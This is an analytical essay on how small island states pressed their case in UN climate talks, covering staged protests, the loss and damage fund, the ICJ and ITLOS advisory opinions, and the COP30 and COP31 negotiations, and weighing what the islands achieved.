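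The presidency then brought both groups together with rich countries in a small upstairs room, away from the cameras. Dlouhy, Ainger and Rathi reconstructed the two and a half hours of bargaining that followed. The rich countries agreed to describe the $300 billion as "at least" that amount, to aim to triple the money flowing through UN climate funds by 2030, and to review the target that year. They refused to change what kinds of finance would count. A follow-up process would explore minimum shares, but the decision did not guarantee any. The sum stayed at $300 billion, and the walkout did not produce that figure, because rich countries had already raised their offer from $250 billion before it happened.

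Of the seven scenes, this one has the clearest link to concessions. They followed within hours and included more money through funds that AOSIS trusts, which it had asked for. The presidency still needed the islands' agreement, and a walkout on the last night meant the whole conference might fail.

But the islands could not risk that outcome. Negotiators from poor countries heard that they would get a worse offer the following year, with Donald Trump back in office and Western budgets under more pressure. "If it collapses, then where do we go?" Robertson asked afterwards. Rich countries could reasonably expect AOSIS to return, so they had to give it a hearing and better wording, but not much more money.

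### Has anyone measured the effect?

No study appears to measure whether any of these seven scenes changed public opinion or a government's negotiating position. The case for their influence rests on the order of events and the accounts of participants, many of whom had an interest in the answer. Ourbak and Magnan cite the underwater cabinet meeting as a well-known example of the islands' success in raising awareness, but do not measure its effect.

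The closest evidence on the effect of such scenes comes from research on news coverage. Researchers examined two decades of American, British and Australian newspaper reporting on Pacific islands and climate change, and interviewed journalists and Pacific stakeholders. They found that coverage increases around the UN climate meetings and that its language shifts away from vulnerability. This makes it harder to attribute coverage to a scene such as Kofe's, because Tuvalu would have received more attention during COP26 anyway. A fair test might compare coverage of Tuvalu before and after the film with coverage of Kiribati, another atoll state, over the same days. Testing the film's effect on negotiators would be harder and would require records of their positions before and after it.

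In *The COP29-negotiations in Baku*, Hansen (2025) applied critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language serves power, to speeches by small island and developed countries. This method can show what speakers were trying to do, but not whether anyone in Baku changed their mind.

### How staging fails

A scene at the talks most often fails by drawing applause, which looks like success but lets the audience show sympathy and then carry on as before. Jetñil-Kijiner and Rasmussen both received standing ovations that committed no government to anything. A campaigner can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand who in the room has to do what next, as Fry did when he asked for a contact group.

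A spectacle can also draw attention away from the demand. When a Norwegian politician nominated Kofe for the Nobel Peace Prize, news reports covered his speech in the sea at length and largely left out his work on securing Tuvalu's maritime boundaries. A minister standing in water is easy to describe without mentioning loss and damage. Fry's protest was harder to separate from its purpose, because explaining why the plenary had stopped required explaining what Tuvalu wanted. Democracy Now! (2009), an American news programme, reported both the proposed protocol and the 1.5 °C limit.

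Repetition probably weakens the effect too, although nobody seems to have measured this either. Nasheed said in 2009 that "we are all going to die" if Copenhagen failed. In 2021 Mottley asked how many more pictures of suffering people leaders would have to see on their screens before they were moved. Three years later Schuster wrote, "We are literally sinking," and added that he was not exaggerating. As a description of atolls in general, this was an exaggeration, since most of Tuvalu's islands had grown over the previous decades. Each new speaker has to find something different to say or be more alarming than the last, and trying to be more alarming easily leads to claims that opponents can disprove.

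At Copenhagen's closing plenary, Sudan's delegate compared the Accord, which Fry had also attacked, to the Holocaust. Britain, Mexico, Grenada and others called on him to withdraw the remark. For the Accord's supporters, that was much easier than defending its contents.

The islands were divided that night. Fry rejected the Accord, but the Maldives supported it as a basis for a binding treaty in 2010. The Maldives Independent's *Tepid response to Copenhagen accord, but a win for the Maldives* (2009) reports that Nasheed had urged governments "to leave pride aside" and accept it, and that the Danish prime minister called him "the real hero of Copenhagen". Grenada, speaking for AOSIS, also stood by the document and called the leaders' negotiations "sincere and legitimate", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

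Both positions were defensible. Nasheed thought a weak agreement was better than none, and Fry feared that it would replace the only binding one. Fry's authority came from speaking for people whose country was at risk, but Nasheed could claim the same authority in supporting the Accord. Governments that wanted the Accord could point to the Maldives and Grenada whenever anyone called it a betrayal of the islands.

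## Turning the claim into money and court rulings

Ian Fry complained, among other things, that the Copenhagen Accord contained no international insurance mechanism. The islands had wanted one since before the Convention existed. In December 1991 Vanuatu, speaking for AOSIS, proposed that industrialised countries pay into a pool to compensate low-lying states for damage from rising seas. Each country's contribution would be based half on its national income and half on its carbon dioxide emissions. The islands adapted this formula from a 1963 European treaty on nuclear accidents, in which governments agreed to share the cost of very large claims according to their income and the power of their reactors.

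Such a pool would have let an island claim for lost land without proving whose emissions had caused the loss. But industrialised countries would have had to pay by formula for damage that nobody could yet estimate, and they did not agree to it. In the Convention, governments promised only to give "full consideration" to what vulnerable countries might need, including insurance.

### Article 8 and the clause on liability

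The phrase "loss and damage" first appeared in a COP decision at Bali in 2007. Governments could easily agree on it because it describes harm without settling who should pay. A year later in Poznań, AOSIS proposed a mechanism that would combine insurance, compensation for gradual losses and help with managing risk. In Warsaw in 2013, governments created a much smaller body, a committee that would share expertise but had no money to give out. They agreed even to that only under pressure, after Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines just before the conference and the G77 and China walked out of a late-night session on the subject.

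In Paris in 2015, the islands wanted loss and damage to have its own article in the treaty, while the United States preferred to treat it as part of adaptation. They got Article 8, in which governments "recognize the importance of averting, minimizing and addressing loss and damage". But the United States secured paragraph 51 of the accompanying decision, under which Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

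John Kerry, the American secretary of state, openly defended the clause at the time, saying that his country did not oppose help with loss and damage, but that Congress would never accept an agreement that gave victims a legal remedy, and that insisting on one would kill the deal. By his account, the United States could not have joined the agreement without the clause. The clause also seems to have been a condition for getting a separate article on loss and damage. It is less clear that the islands gave up liability in return for the mention of 1.5 °C. The Americans discussed both with the islands in the last days of the conference, but that does not prove that one was traded for the other.

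The islands gave up fewer legal rights than the wording suggests. In Article 8, governments only recognise the importance of addressing loss and damage, which does not oblige them to pay anyone, so the article would have been a weak basis for a claim even without paragraph 51. The exclusion also applies only to that article, not to the rest of international law. Nauru, Vanuatu and others declared when they joined the Agreement that they were not renouncing any rights under the general law of state responsibility.

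The political damage was greater, because rich countries insisted on the same exclusion at every later step. Governments repeated it when they put loss and damage funding on the COP27 agenda in 2022, and again when they opened the fund a year later. They said the fund's money was based on "cooperation and facilitation", which is close to calling it aid.

### The fund

Developing countries asked for a loss and damage facility in Glasgow in 2021 and got a three-year dialogue instead. The next summer, floods in Pakistan affected about 33 million people. Pakistan chaired the G77 and China that year, and at COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh the whole group demanded a fund. The European Union dropped its opposition in the last days of the conference, and the United States followed.

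AOSIS had the oldest claim to the idea of a loss and damage fund, but it could not have won the fund alone. More than 130 developing countries were asking for it, and the worst recent disaster had struck one of the largest of them. Elizabeth Thompson, a Barbadian ambassador who sits on the fund's Board, recalls in Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year and what comes next* that governments had for years treated the issue as "something that would never happen". Rich countries had feared that a fund would imply they were liable and commit them to unlimited payments.

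The terms they accepted removed most of that risk. According to UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*, the fund can help with sudden disasters, slow changes and non-economic losses, so its mandate covers a shrinking atoll or a flooded burial ground. But nobody has to pay into it, and it has no counterpart to the islands' 1991 formula. COP28 opened the fund on the conference's first day, and Schalatek (2026), in *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage*, puts the pledges made there at $661 million.

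| The fund's money in 2026 | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Pledged, October | More than 820 |
| Available, 7 July | 474 |
| Promised in signed agreements but not yet paid, 7 July | 128 |
| Pledged without a signed agreement, 7 July | 197 |
| Set aside for first projects after the July Board meeting | 342 |
| Requested by developing countries, October | About 2,800 |
| Estimated yearly loss and damage in developing countries by 2030 | About 400,000 |

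The July figures come from *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) and the October figures from *UN climate fund promises just $20 million for Nepal flood recovery* (ABC News, 2026). *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (Fill The Fund, 2026) cites the estimate of need. Fill The Fund campaigns for larger contributions, and the estimate covers all developing countries' economic losses, many of which no fund would be expected to repay in full. Even so, government pledges since 2023 total about 0.2% of one year's estimated losses. The money set aside for projects would cover roughly an eighth of the requests already made.

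The fund has been slow to spend even what it has. In July 2026 its Board considered its first four requests, from Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and two AOSIS members, Jamaica and Haiti. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) puts their total at $77.4 million. The Board approved none of them, according to ActionAid USA's *A deeply frustrating experience* (2026). In *Starved for Resources* (2026), the same campaigners complained that the fund had "still not disbursed a single cent to affected communities". They blame much of the delay on the World Bank, which hosts the fund. Governments had chosen the bank because using it was supposed to be quicker than building a new institution.

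The first money came within reach after a disaster in the Himalayas rather than on an island. On 26 August 2026 a mountainside collapsed and sent a flood through parts of Nepal and China, killing more than 1,400 people. Nepal's ministers wrote to the fund five days later. Board members from the Least Developed Countries, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region demanded an emergency meeting, and at that meeting, on 22 October, the Board set aside $20 million. Nepal estimates that rebuilding will cost at least $4.7 billion. It cannot spend the $20 million until it submits a proposal and the Board approves it. Harjeet Singh, who leads the Fill The Fund campaign, said rich countries had kept insisting that the decision must not set a precedent.

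Rich countries hold 12 of the Board's 26 seats and developing countries 14, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Climate loss and damage fund moves to consider urgent support for Nepal* (2026). That majority helps developing countries decide how to spend the money but not how much there is. In July the Board's rich members wanted to "encourage" new contributions rather than "urge" them. They lost on the wording but refused to hold a pledging conference in 2026. South Africa's member, Richard Sherman, was uneasy about counting promissory notes (written promises to pay on demand) as money in hand. Palmuu thinks he had Britain in mind, which had halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund earlier in the year. The Board's co-chairs warned that the fund could run out of capital by the end of 2027.

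In 2025 AOSIS won a guaranteed share of the loss and damage fund, something it had failed to get in Baku the year before. Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks climate finance, reports that half of the original $250 million for first projects was reserved for small islands and the LDCs. The guarantee is useful, but the fund is too small for half of it to rebuild many harbours. Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, who runs the fund, told Pacific leaders at COP31 that it had to move "from being ridiculous to being relevant" (PINA (2026), *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action*). At the same conference New Zealand argued that it was too early to give the fund more guidance, since it had not yet approved its first requests (Hong (2026), *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*). The Board planned to meet again in Manila in December.

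### Law students and the General Assembly

The islands could also ask a court what other states owed them. Palau's president told the General Assembly in 2011 that he would seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, but the plan never reached a vote. In 2019, 27 law students from several island countries took up the idea at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu. They formed a campaign called Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change and wrote to the region's governments, and Vanuatu's government agreed to lead.

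An advisory opinion is a court's statement of what the law requires. It is not binding, as a judgment would be, but the court can give it without the consent of the states whose conduct is in question. The General Assembly can request one by majority vote, which suited the islands far better than the climate talks did. The 106 countries that wanted a 1.5 °C limit in Paris could not impose it, but a similar number could win a vote in the General Assembly.

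Vanuatu still spent more than a year gathering support. It drafted the request with countries from several regions, and its president sought support for it at COP27, as PINA's *Vanuatu President seeks support for ICJ resolution at climate summit* (2022) reports. The drafters asked what duties states have to protect the climate and what follows legally when they cause significant harm, especially to small islands. They named no country, which made the request easier to support and harder to attack. More than 130 governments co-sponsored it, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 29 March 2023. The United States had doubts about going to court but did not call a vote, which it would have lost.

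A smaller group of islands had found a quicker way to a different court. Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu signed an agreement in Glasgow in 2021 creating a commission of small island states, partly so that it could ask for an opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which interprets the UN's main treaty on the oceans. The commission could ask without anyone else's permission. It did so in December 2022 and received the opinion 17 months later.

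### What the judges decided

The tribunal held unanimously on 21 May 2024 that greenhouse gas emissions are pollution of the marine environment, because the sea absorbs the carbon dioxide and the heat. States that have joined the oceans treaty must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control this pollution. This is a duty of effort, like "pursuing efforts" in the Paris Agreement, but the judges set a strict standard for it. Governments must judge what is necessary by the best available science and by international goals, particularly 1.5 °C, and they cannot assume that complying with the Paris Agreement is enough.

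The ICJ's opinion of 23 July 2025, also unanimous, went further. It found that, in addition to any treaty obligations, every state has a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate under customary law, the unwritten law that binds all countries. Large emitters, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, had argued that only the climate treaties applied. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but it still has this duty because a country cannot escape customary law by leaving a treaty.

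The judges treated 1.5 °C as the "primary" temperature goal that the parties had agreed. They relied on the Paris Agreement, where the figure comes after "well below 2 °C", and on later COP decisions in which governments had resolved to pursue the lower limit. Those decisions had looked like diplomatic phrasing when governments adopted them, and the AOSIS delegates who spent years defending the figure at successive COPs did not know that a court would use them as evidence. The court also limited governments' freedom over their national plans, holding that each plan must reflect the government's highest possible ambition and that the plans together must be capable of meeting the 1.5 °C goal.

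A state that breaks these duties has to stop, and it may owe full reparation, including compensation. The court said that a failure to act on the production or burning of fossil fuels, or on subsidies and exploration licences for them, could be such a breach. That should be uncomfortable for some AOSIS members, including Guyana, which has become a large oil producer, and Trinidad and Tobago.

Since the climate treaties do not displace the general rules on responsibility, paragraph 51 of the Paris decision does not protect anyone from a claim based on other law. But a claimant has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between a state's wrongful act and the harm. The Nepal flood shows how hard this is to prove. World Weather Attribution, a group that studies the role of climate change in disasters, found within weeks that warming had thinned the glaciers and thawed the frozen ground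 that held the mountainside together. A court would also need to know how much of that warming came from one country's emissions, and how much of those emissions broke the law. The judges said that such a link is not impossible to prove, but they left that to future cases and did not hold any particular state responsible or set a sum to be paid.

The court said that once a state exists, losing one of its constituent elements, such as its territory, "would not necessarily" end its statehood. It also found that states need not redraw their maritime boundaries as coastlines retreat. Tuvalu's lawyers can cite both passages, though the first is far from a guarantee of continued statehood.

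### The vote of May 2026

Vanuatu then went back to the General Assembly to ask governments to endorse the opinion. Its first draft, in February 2026, called for full compensation, according to PINA's *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that the United States campaigned for Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution and that other governments proposed amendments. The resolution passed on 20 May by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions.

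The eight countries that voted against the resolution were the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Israel, Belarus, Liberia and Yemen (allAfrica, 2026). Four are among the world's larger emitters. China, India and the members of the European Union did not vote against it, so most of the world's emissions come from countries that supported the resolution or did not oppose it. Internazionale reads the result as a sign of American isolation. That is fair, but no country recorded an objection when the General Assembly requested the opinion in 2023, and by 2026 governments had a better idea of what it might cost them.

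Saudi Arabia's conduct shows how selective governments can be about legal duties. In July, seven weeks after Saudi Arabia voted against the resolution, its member on the fund's Board argued that rich countries had a legal obligation to pay. He relied on the Convention and the Paris Agreement, under which Saudi Arabia counts as a developing country, whereas the court's broader rules apply to it as well.

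The resolution had no immediate practical effect, and the opinion was first used to support arguments that others were already making. In September, AOSIS cited the court when it told governments that they could not abandon the 1.5 °C goal. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that lawyers will use the resolution as a reference point in future cases. A court in the Netherlands has already cited the ICJ in ruling that the government was not doing enough to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island under Dutch rule.

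### Which route suits a weak state?

| | Negotiating a fund | Seeking an advisory opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 31 years from the first proposal to an agreed fund, and almost four more before it set aside money for a disaster | Six years from the students' campaign to the ICJ opinion; 17 months from request to answer at the tribunal |
| Cost | Negotiators at every COP and Board meeting, for as long as the fund lasts | Lawyers and diplomats for a few years, and the risk of angering a powerful state |
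| Whose consent | Every government at the COP, then each donor for each contribution | A majority in the General Assembly, or a few like-minded states at the tribunal |
| What a state can enforce | Very little, since pledges are voluntary and payments can be late | Nothing directly, though national courts may apply the reasoning |

Comparing how long the negotiations and the courts took slightly overstates the courts' advantage, because the students and their lawyers could build on three decades of treaties, COP decisions and climate science, much of which the islands had helped to bring about. Judges asked for an opinion in 1991 would have had far less law to interpret, and they might have found no duty to prevent climate harm. That would have given large emitters an argument to use for years. The islands could not have withdrawn the question once they had the answer, whereas a poor negotiating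 result is easier to reopen at the next COP.

Opinions are still the better first step for a government with few staff and little money. The request needs only a majority, the court charges no fee, and the states most likely to lose cannot stop the judges from answering. But an opinion does not award compensation. To get that from another state, an island would normally have to bring a full case, which the ICJ can hear only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States, China and Russia have not accepted it for disputes in general. If an island won, it would have to ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, where all three have a veto.

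Vanuatu's 1991 proposal for a pool was attractive because a fund can pay without anyone proving fault, but a fund can also stop paying. Funds and court rulings therefore work better together, since a donor that knows a court might one day find it liable has more reason to contribute now. So far the effect is hard to see in the pledges, which rose from $661 million to only about $820 million between COP28 and October 2026, a period that included both opinions.

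The judges' reasoning has most force in national courts, because a government usually obeys its own courts. The people of Bonaire could use a Dutch court because the Netherlands governs their island. But Tuvalu is an independent country, and its citizens may have no right to sue in the courts of the countries whose emissions threaten them most.

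## Judging what the islands' moral voice achieved

By late 2026, after 36 years of work, the islands had secured a treaty limit on warming, a fund and two court opinions, but the world was about to exceed that limit. Admirers of AOSIS tend to cite its speeches and the wording it won, while critics point to emissions and to how little money has arrived. Both can be right. A government can get a hearing, wording, money or lower emissions without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

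### What would count as evidence

Applause is poor evidence that other governments listened to the islands. Better evidence is that those governments consulted them before settling a text, or changed a plan because the islands might object. Researchers can also compare what AOSIS asked for with the treaty wording governments adopted, but a match doesn't always show that the islands influenced it. The islands got the 1990 baseline they wanted in Kyoto, for example, but much larger parties had wanted it too. A match is much stronger evidence if the islands asked first, others resisted, and governments then changed the text to bring it closer to the islands' position.

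Payments are better evidence than pledges of the islands' effect on funding, but if equally poor and exposed countries outside AOSIS received just as much, the bloc's advocacy probably added little. The islands' effect on emissions is the hardest to judge, because they have almost none of their own to cut. The evidence would have to be that something the islands had won led another country to close a power station early or pass a law.

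| Result | Points in the islands' favour | Points against |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | Reserved seats on UN climate bodies; a private meeting with rich countries after the Baku walkout | Outside the hall when COP28 adopted its main decision; had to walk out in Baku to get that meeting |
| Words in texts | The 1.5 °C limit, which AOSIS proposed seven years before Paris | No fossil fuel phase-out at COP28; no liability for loss and damage |
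| Money | A guaranteed share of the loss and damage fund's first projects | Requests to the fund are about eight times the money set aside for those projects |
| Lower emissions | The 1.5 °C demand led to research that supports net-zero targets for 2050 | Many other causes of any cuts; the world will still pass 1.5 °C |

### Warming since Paris

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) regularly estimates how much the world would warm by the end of the century under governments' policies. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the estimate was 3–3.5 °C. In UNEP's 2025 assessment it was 2.8 °C, or 2.3–2.5 °C if every government carried out its latest national plan. The newer estimates are a real improvement, but they are still above both the 1.5 °C and 2 °C named in the Agreement.

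Temperatures have kept rising. The hottest year in a 175-year record was 2024, at about 1.55 °C above pre-industrial levels, according to World Meteorological Organization figures cited in EcoPortal's *Los estados insulares dan por insuficiente el texto de la COP31* (2026). By 2026 UNEP had concluded that the world could no longer avoid passing 1.5 °C, as Fiji's chief negotiator, Sivendra Michael, notes in *Why we stay in the room* (2026). Officials now talk about limiting the "overshoot", meaning how far warming goes past 1.5 °C and how long it stays there. In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that the chance to keep it "as short and shallow as possible" was rapidly disappearing (PINA, *No deal*, 2026).

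The evidence doesn't show that the islands caused the fall in projected warming, because nobody can observe how the ten years after Paris would have gone if the treaty hadn't mentioned 1.5 °C. Part of the difference between the two projections comes from newer data and better models. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries also became far cheaper over the decade, partly thanks to Chinese industrial policy, and many buyers wanted them for their price. Some governments would have passed the same climate laws under a 2 °C limit.

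The islands may still have contributed something. Many governments chose 2050 as their net-zero date after the IPCC's 2018 report, which the islands' demand had prompted. The islands may also have contributed through the Dutch ruling on Bonaire, since the judges cited the International Court of Justice.

Even a small contribution from the islands' campaign would matter. Suppose, for illustration, that it accounts for a tenth of the fall in projected warming since Paris. It would then have lowered projected warming by between 0.02 and 0.07 °C. That is far too little to detect, but AOSIS members emit so little that shutting down every engine and power plant they own could hardly have achieved more.

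### Belém: the islands give way

At COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the small islands were heard but did not get the wording they wanted on fossil fuels. Michael was one of fewer than fifty negotiators whom the presidency brought together to finish the main decision. He writes in Islands Business' *Defending ambition in Belém* that they worked for more than 27 hours. The islands and more than 80 other countries wanted the text to mention fossil fuels explicitly, in line with what governments had agreed at COP28. Some governments were ready to walk away rather than accept this, and the islands gave in.

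Instead, the conference president, André Corrêa do Lago, offered to draw up "roadmaps" on fossil fuels and deforestation outside the formal UN process, and the countries that had wanted more accepted, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Belém*. Rich countries also agreed, at least on paper, to triple adaptation finance. Michael calls the islands' retreat "a calculated choice to preserve the multilateral process itself", because the UN is the only forum where their voices carry legal weight.

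His reasoning is sound, but it also explains why the islands are easy to outwait. If they need the process more than their opponents do, the side more willing to wreck it has the advantage. Fiji was in the room for the entire negotiation and still lost the wording it wanted.

### Antalya: the islands refuse

A year later the islands had unusually good access to the people in charge. Türkiye hosted COP31 in Antalya and held the presidency, but Australia presided over the negotiations on behalf of a Pacific bid. Governments held a preparatory meeting in Nadi, Fiji, with a session for leaders in Tuvalu. These talks led on 6 October to the Taku Pakasoa Declaration, which called for deep and rapid emission cuts to keep the overshoot small.

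AOSIS's chair, Ilana Seid of Palau, told Delgado and Fraser (2026), in *With heightened stakes, the world's small islands demand 'more action'*, that single islands have little leverage but together "we can speak pretty loudly and pretty strongly". The islands wanted a science-based response to overshoot, finance that their communities could get, and no retreat from what governments had agreed at COP28. They also asked oil producers to put more money into the Pacific Resilience Facility, a regional fund. Fiji's need was immediate, as it declared a state of disaster over a drought on 18 November, while its negotiators were in Antalya.

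For a while, the negotiations seemed to be moving the islands' way. *COP31 draft recognises Pacific climate demands, but leaves questions over delivery* (Tikotikovatu-Sefeti, 2026) reported on 19 November that a revised draft included several longstanding Pacific demands. The final version of the main political decision, which the presidency called the Antalya Pact, came out in the early hours of Sunday 22 November, more than a day after the conference was due to end. Michael and AOSIS's closing statement, as reported by EcoPortal, list many of the islands' objections to it. The prime minister of the Bahamas adds more in *Statement by the Hon. Philip Davis, KC, MP, Prime Minister* (Davis, 2026).

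| What the islands wanted | What the final draft contained |
|---|---|
| The COP28 commitment to transition away from fossil fuels | No mention of fossil fuels |
| A science-based response to overshoot | A statement that the world was on course to pass 1.5 °C, and a "collective global aspiration" for gigatonne-scale carbon capture by 2035 |
| A defined path to triple adaptation finance | Tripling, with no baseline; the proposed target of $120 billion a year was gone |
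| Recognition of the International Court of Justice's opinion | None |

The missing baseline mattered because a government that signed the pact could have chosen whichever starting point suited it. Rich countries provided about $30 billion of public adaptation finance in 2024, so tripling that would give $90 billion, whereas a target of $120 billion implies starting from $40 billion. UNEP estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035.

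The carbon capture clause was worse for the islands than no clause would have been. The pact also covered using the captured gas, which the islands took to mean pumping it into oil wells to bring up more oil. *Marshall Islands refuses to join consensus at COP31* (Ganivatu, 2026) reports that Kathy Jetñil-Kijiner, the Marshall Islands' lead negotiator, told the closing plenary that this was "the worst possible response to overshoot". Her poem had moved world leaders in 2014 but asked them for nothing specific, whereas this time she had a text she could refuse. She called accepting it "a betrayal to the Marshallese people".

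The EU, the UK and "several climate-vulnerable nations" also rejected the pact in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), and allAfrica adds Panama. A presidency can sometimes gavel a decision through over one small country's protest, but it could hardly do that to the EU, so the islands' refusal probably mattered less to the outcome than Europe's.

The pact failed, but governments adopted 46 other decisions from an agenda of 67 main items, according to Islands Business' *Fiji says COP 31 outcome exposed divisions*. Unfortunately for the islands, the items that failed included a work programme on cutting emissions and guidance for national climate plans. Both go automatically to the next COP, in Addis Ababa in 2027, as the five draft protocols did after Copenhagen.

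### Was it right to refuse?

Michael argues that a bad agreement would have been worse than none. Each COP decision becomes the starting point for the next, so a text that mentioned carbon capture but not fossil fuels would have been the most the islands could hope for in Addis Ababa. With no pact, the COP28 commitment remains the minimum.

Michael's argument is only partly convincing. At COP30 the islands had accepted a main decision that did not mention fossil fuels, and by his own account the COP28 commitment survived. A new decision does not repeal an earlier commitment by leaving it out. His objection to the carbon capture target is stronger, because the target would have been a new aim that oil producers could cite in later years as one the islands had agreed to.

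He also compares Antalya with Copenhagen, where he says small islands refused a deal made by a few leaders and saw 1.5 °C enter a treaty six years later. But the islands were divided over the Copenhagen Accord. Some tried to stop it, though its promise to consider 1.5 °C helped the islands keep that limit under negotiation. They have no such document after Antalya.

The refusal left Pacific leaders without an agreement on finance or new money for their regional fund, PINA reports. Michael admits that the islands lost "a year of political signalling". Rich countries' new public climate finance pledges fell by about 70% in 2026, which suggests that the islands can't count on a better offer next time. AOSIS was still open to further negotiation. In its closing statement, it supported both the current and the next presidency and asked for a solid plan with a clear timetable by the end of 2027.

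### Did AOSIS split?

The islands were much less united in another account of Antalya, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). The report was written for Third World Network, a Malaysia-based organisation that follows the talks from the standpoint of developing countries. Nearly everything in it about the private meetings comes from unnamed sources.

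By this account, EU representatives went to the presidency on the evening of Saturday 21 November with a few members of AOSIS and the Least Developed Countries, in the name of the High Ambition Coalition. They said they would reject any outcome that lacked the fossil fuel roadmap from Belém. Other negotiators, including some from AOSIS, then told the Australians that the decision must contain nothing without consensus. Some said they could not accept a text that included voluntary initiatives, and the roadmap was one. One negotiator reportedly warned the presidency not to assume that a whole group wanted the roadmap just because some of its members had come with the EU.

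Later that night the G77 and China met the Turkish presidency. Countries from AOSIS were again among those who asked the presidency to respect others' limits and avoid signals that would hurt their economies. Chatterjee and Kung do not name these countries. Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago sell oil or gas, so they would have an obvious motive, but that does not show that either was there.

Parts of the story fit what others reported. Carbon Brief also puts the EU and "several" vulnerable countries on the same side, though it leaves unclear what the rest of AOSIS did. Chatterjee and Kung place Fiji in the last huddle over the text, which is consistent with Michael's claim that his team went to every consultation. But their headline blames the EU, and they report a corridor rumour that it had threatened a developing country. They also write that many developing countries were willing to adopt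 the pact despite its faults, which would make the EU's insistence the main obstacle.

In its closing statement, AOSIS refused the pact as a group. Its main complaint was that the text did not sufficiently guarantee the means to act, but it also backed the EU's objection to the missing fossil fuel wording. Davis also says that AOSIS refused the text, as did the Caribbean Community, which was negotiating as its own bloc for the first time at a COP.

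It does not disprove the split, however. A country could oppose the roadmap on Saturday night and still reject the pact on Sunday because it offered too little money. A closing statement is also unlikely to reveal disagreement, since the chair writes it to present a common position. Most likely, the bloc agreed on refusing the final text but disagreed on how hard to push for fossil fuel wording. That would repeat the old division over forests, in which members with something to sell disagreed with the atolls. The split remains plausible but unconfirmed until somebody speaks on the record.

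The numbers are also a reason for caution. Michael writes that more than 130 parties wanted the transition commitment in the text, while Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not support the roadmap. The Convention has fewer than 200 parties, so at least 30 governments must be in both counts. Some may have wanted to repeat the COP28 commitment without endorsing the roadmap, which went further. Chatterjee and Kung probably also counted every member of groups that were divided over the roadmap.

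Blame for the collapse depends on the same question. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a small group blocked fossil fuel language and a majority refused a text without it. Davis accuses a few oil and gas producers of using consensus "as a weapon", but the majority also used the veto that consensus gave both camps.

### Three explanations for the islands' influence

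The record does not establish why large states conceded anything to the islands, especially the 1.5 °C limit. Scholars who credit the islands often start with Copenhagen. In *Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations*, Águeda Corneloup and Mol (2014) examined three of AOSIS's main demands there: the 1.5 °C limit, funding for adaptation and a legally binding outcome. They analysed the islands' positions and strategies and their effect on the talks and the final Accord. They found that the islands had led by brokering deals and supplying ideas, made heavy use of moral claims, and formed coalitions with other governments and non-governmental groups. They concluded that the islands had secured a "surprisingly large part" of their agenda.

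That verdict seems generous on the first and third demands, since the Accord kept the 2 °C limit and was not legally binding. The islands did better on funding. Rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020, but the money was for cutting emissions as well as adaptation, and the whole developing world had been asking for it. The phrase "surprisingly large" makes sense only if one expects countries without wealth or military power to get nothing.

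The leadership explanation is stronger for the years after Copenhagen. AOSIS kept 1.5 °C on the agenda until Paris despite resistance from several large emitters, and the presence of that number in the treaty is hard to explain without the islands.

Another theory holds that weak countries gain power when strong states grant them moral authority, not simply when they share a concern for the climate and voice it together. Whether strong states grant that authority depends on how the weak countries' vulnerability enters debates about global justice inside the strong states. If enough people in a rich country come to feel that they owe something to Tuvalu, their leaders have a reason to concede.

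Canada and Australia offer some support for this. Canada elected a new government less than two months before the 2015 Paris conference, and Australia had changed its prime minister that September. Both countries then joined the High Ambition Coalition. The islands were making the same arguments to new leaders. The United States helped the same coalition in 2015 and has since left the Paris Agreement twice under Donald Trump.

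The theory explains China and Saudi Arabia less well, whose leaders do not face competitive elections. It also overlaps with the leadership explanation, because the islands may have helped create the public concern that later moved the politicians. To separate the two, a researcher would need to find cases where opinion in a large state changed for reasons unrelated to the islands, such as a flood at home, and check whether concessions followed.

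Sceptics say both explanations overlook an obvious reason why large states accepted the 1.5 °C goal, which is that "pursuing efforts" towards it bound them to very little. Large states refused when the islands asked for a fixed emission cut, liability or compulsory payments. Over three decades, the islands have done best when they asked for things that no particular government had to deliver.

Michael's account of Antalya also supports the sceptics. He writes that country after country told his team in closed rooms that it supported Pacific priorities, but that some of the same countries argued against them in wider settings. If shame were a strong force, one would expect governments to support the islands in front of an audience and resist them in private. Instead, they seem to have offered sympathy easily in private and put allies or exports first when others were listening. Michael is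 an interested witness, but he had little reason to invent supporters who then argued against him.

### Telling the explanations apart

At Paris, the islands made some demands that would cost large states little and others that could cost them a lot. Large states accepted a mention of 1.5 °C but refused liability. The islands had the same negotiators, moral case and audiences for both demands, so cost can explain the different outcomes in a way that skill and sympathy can't.

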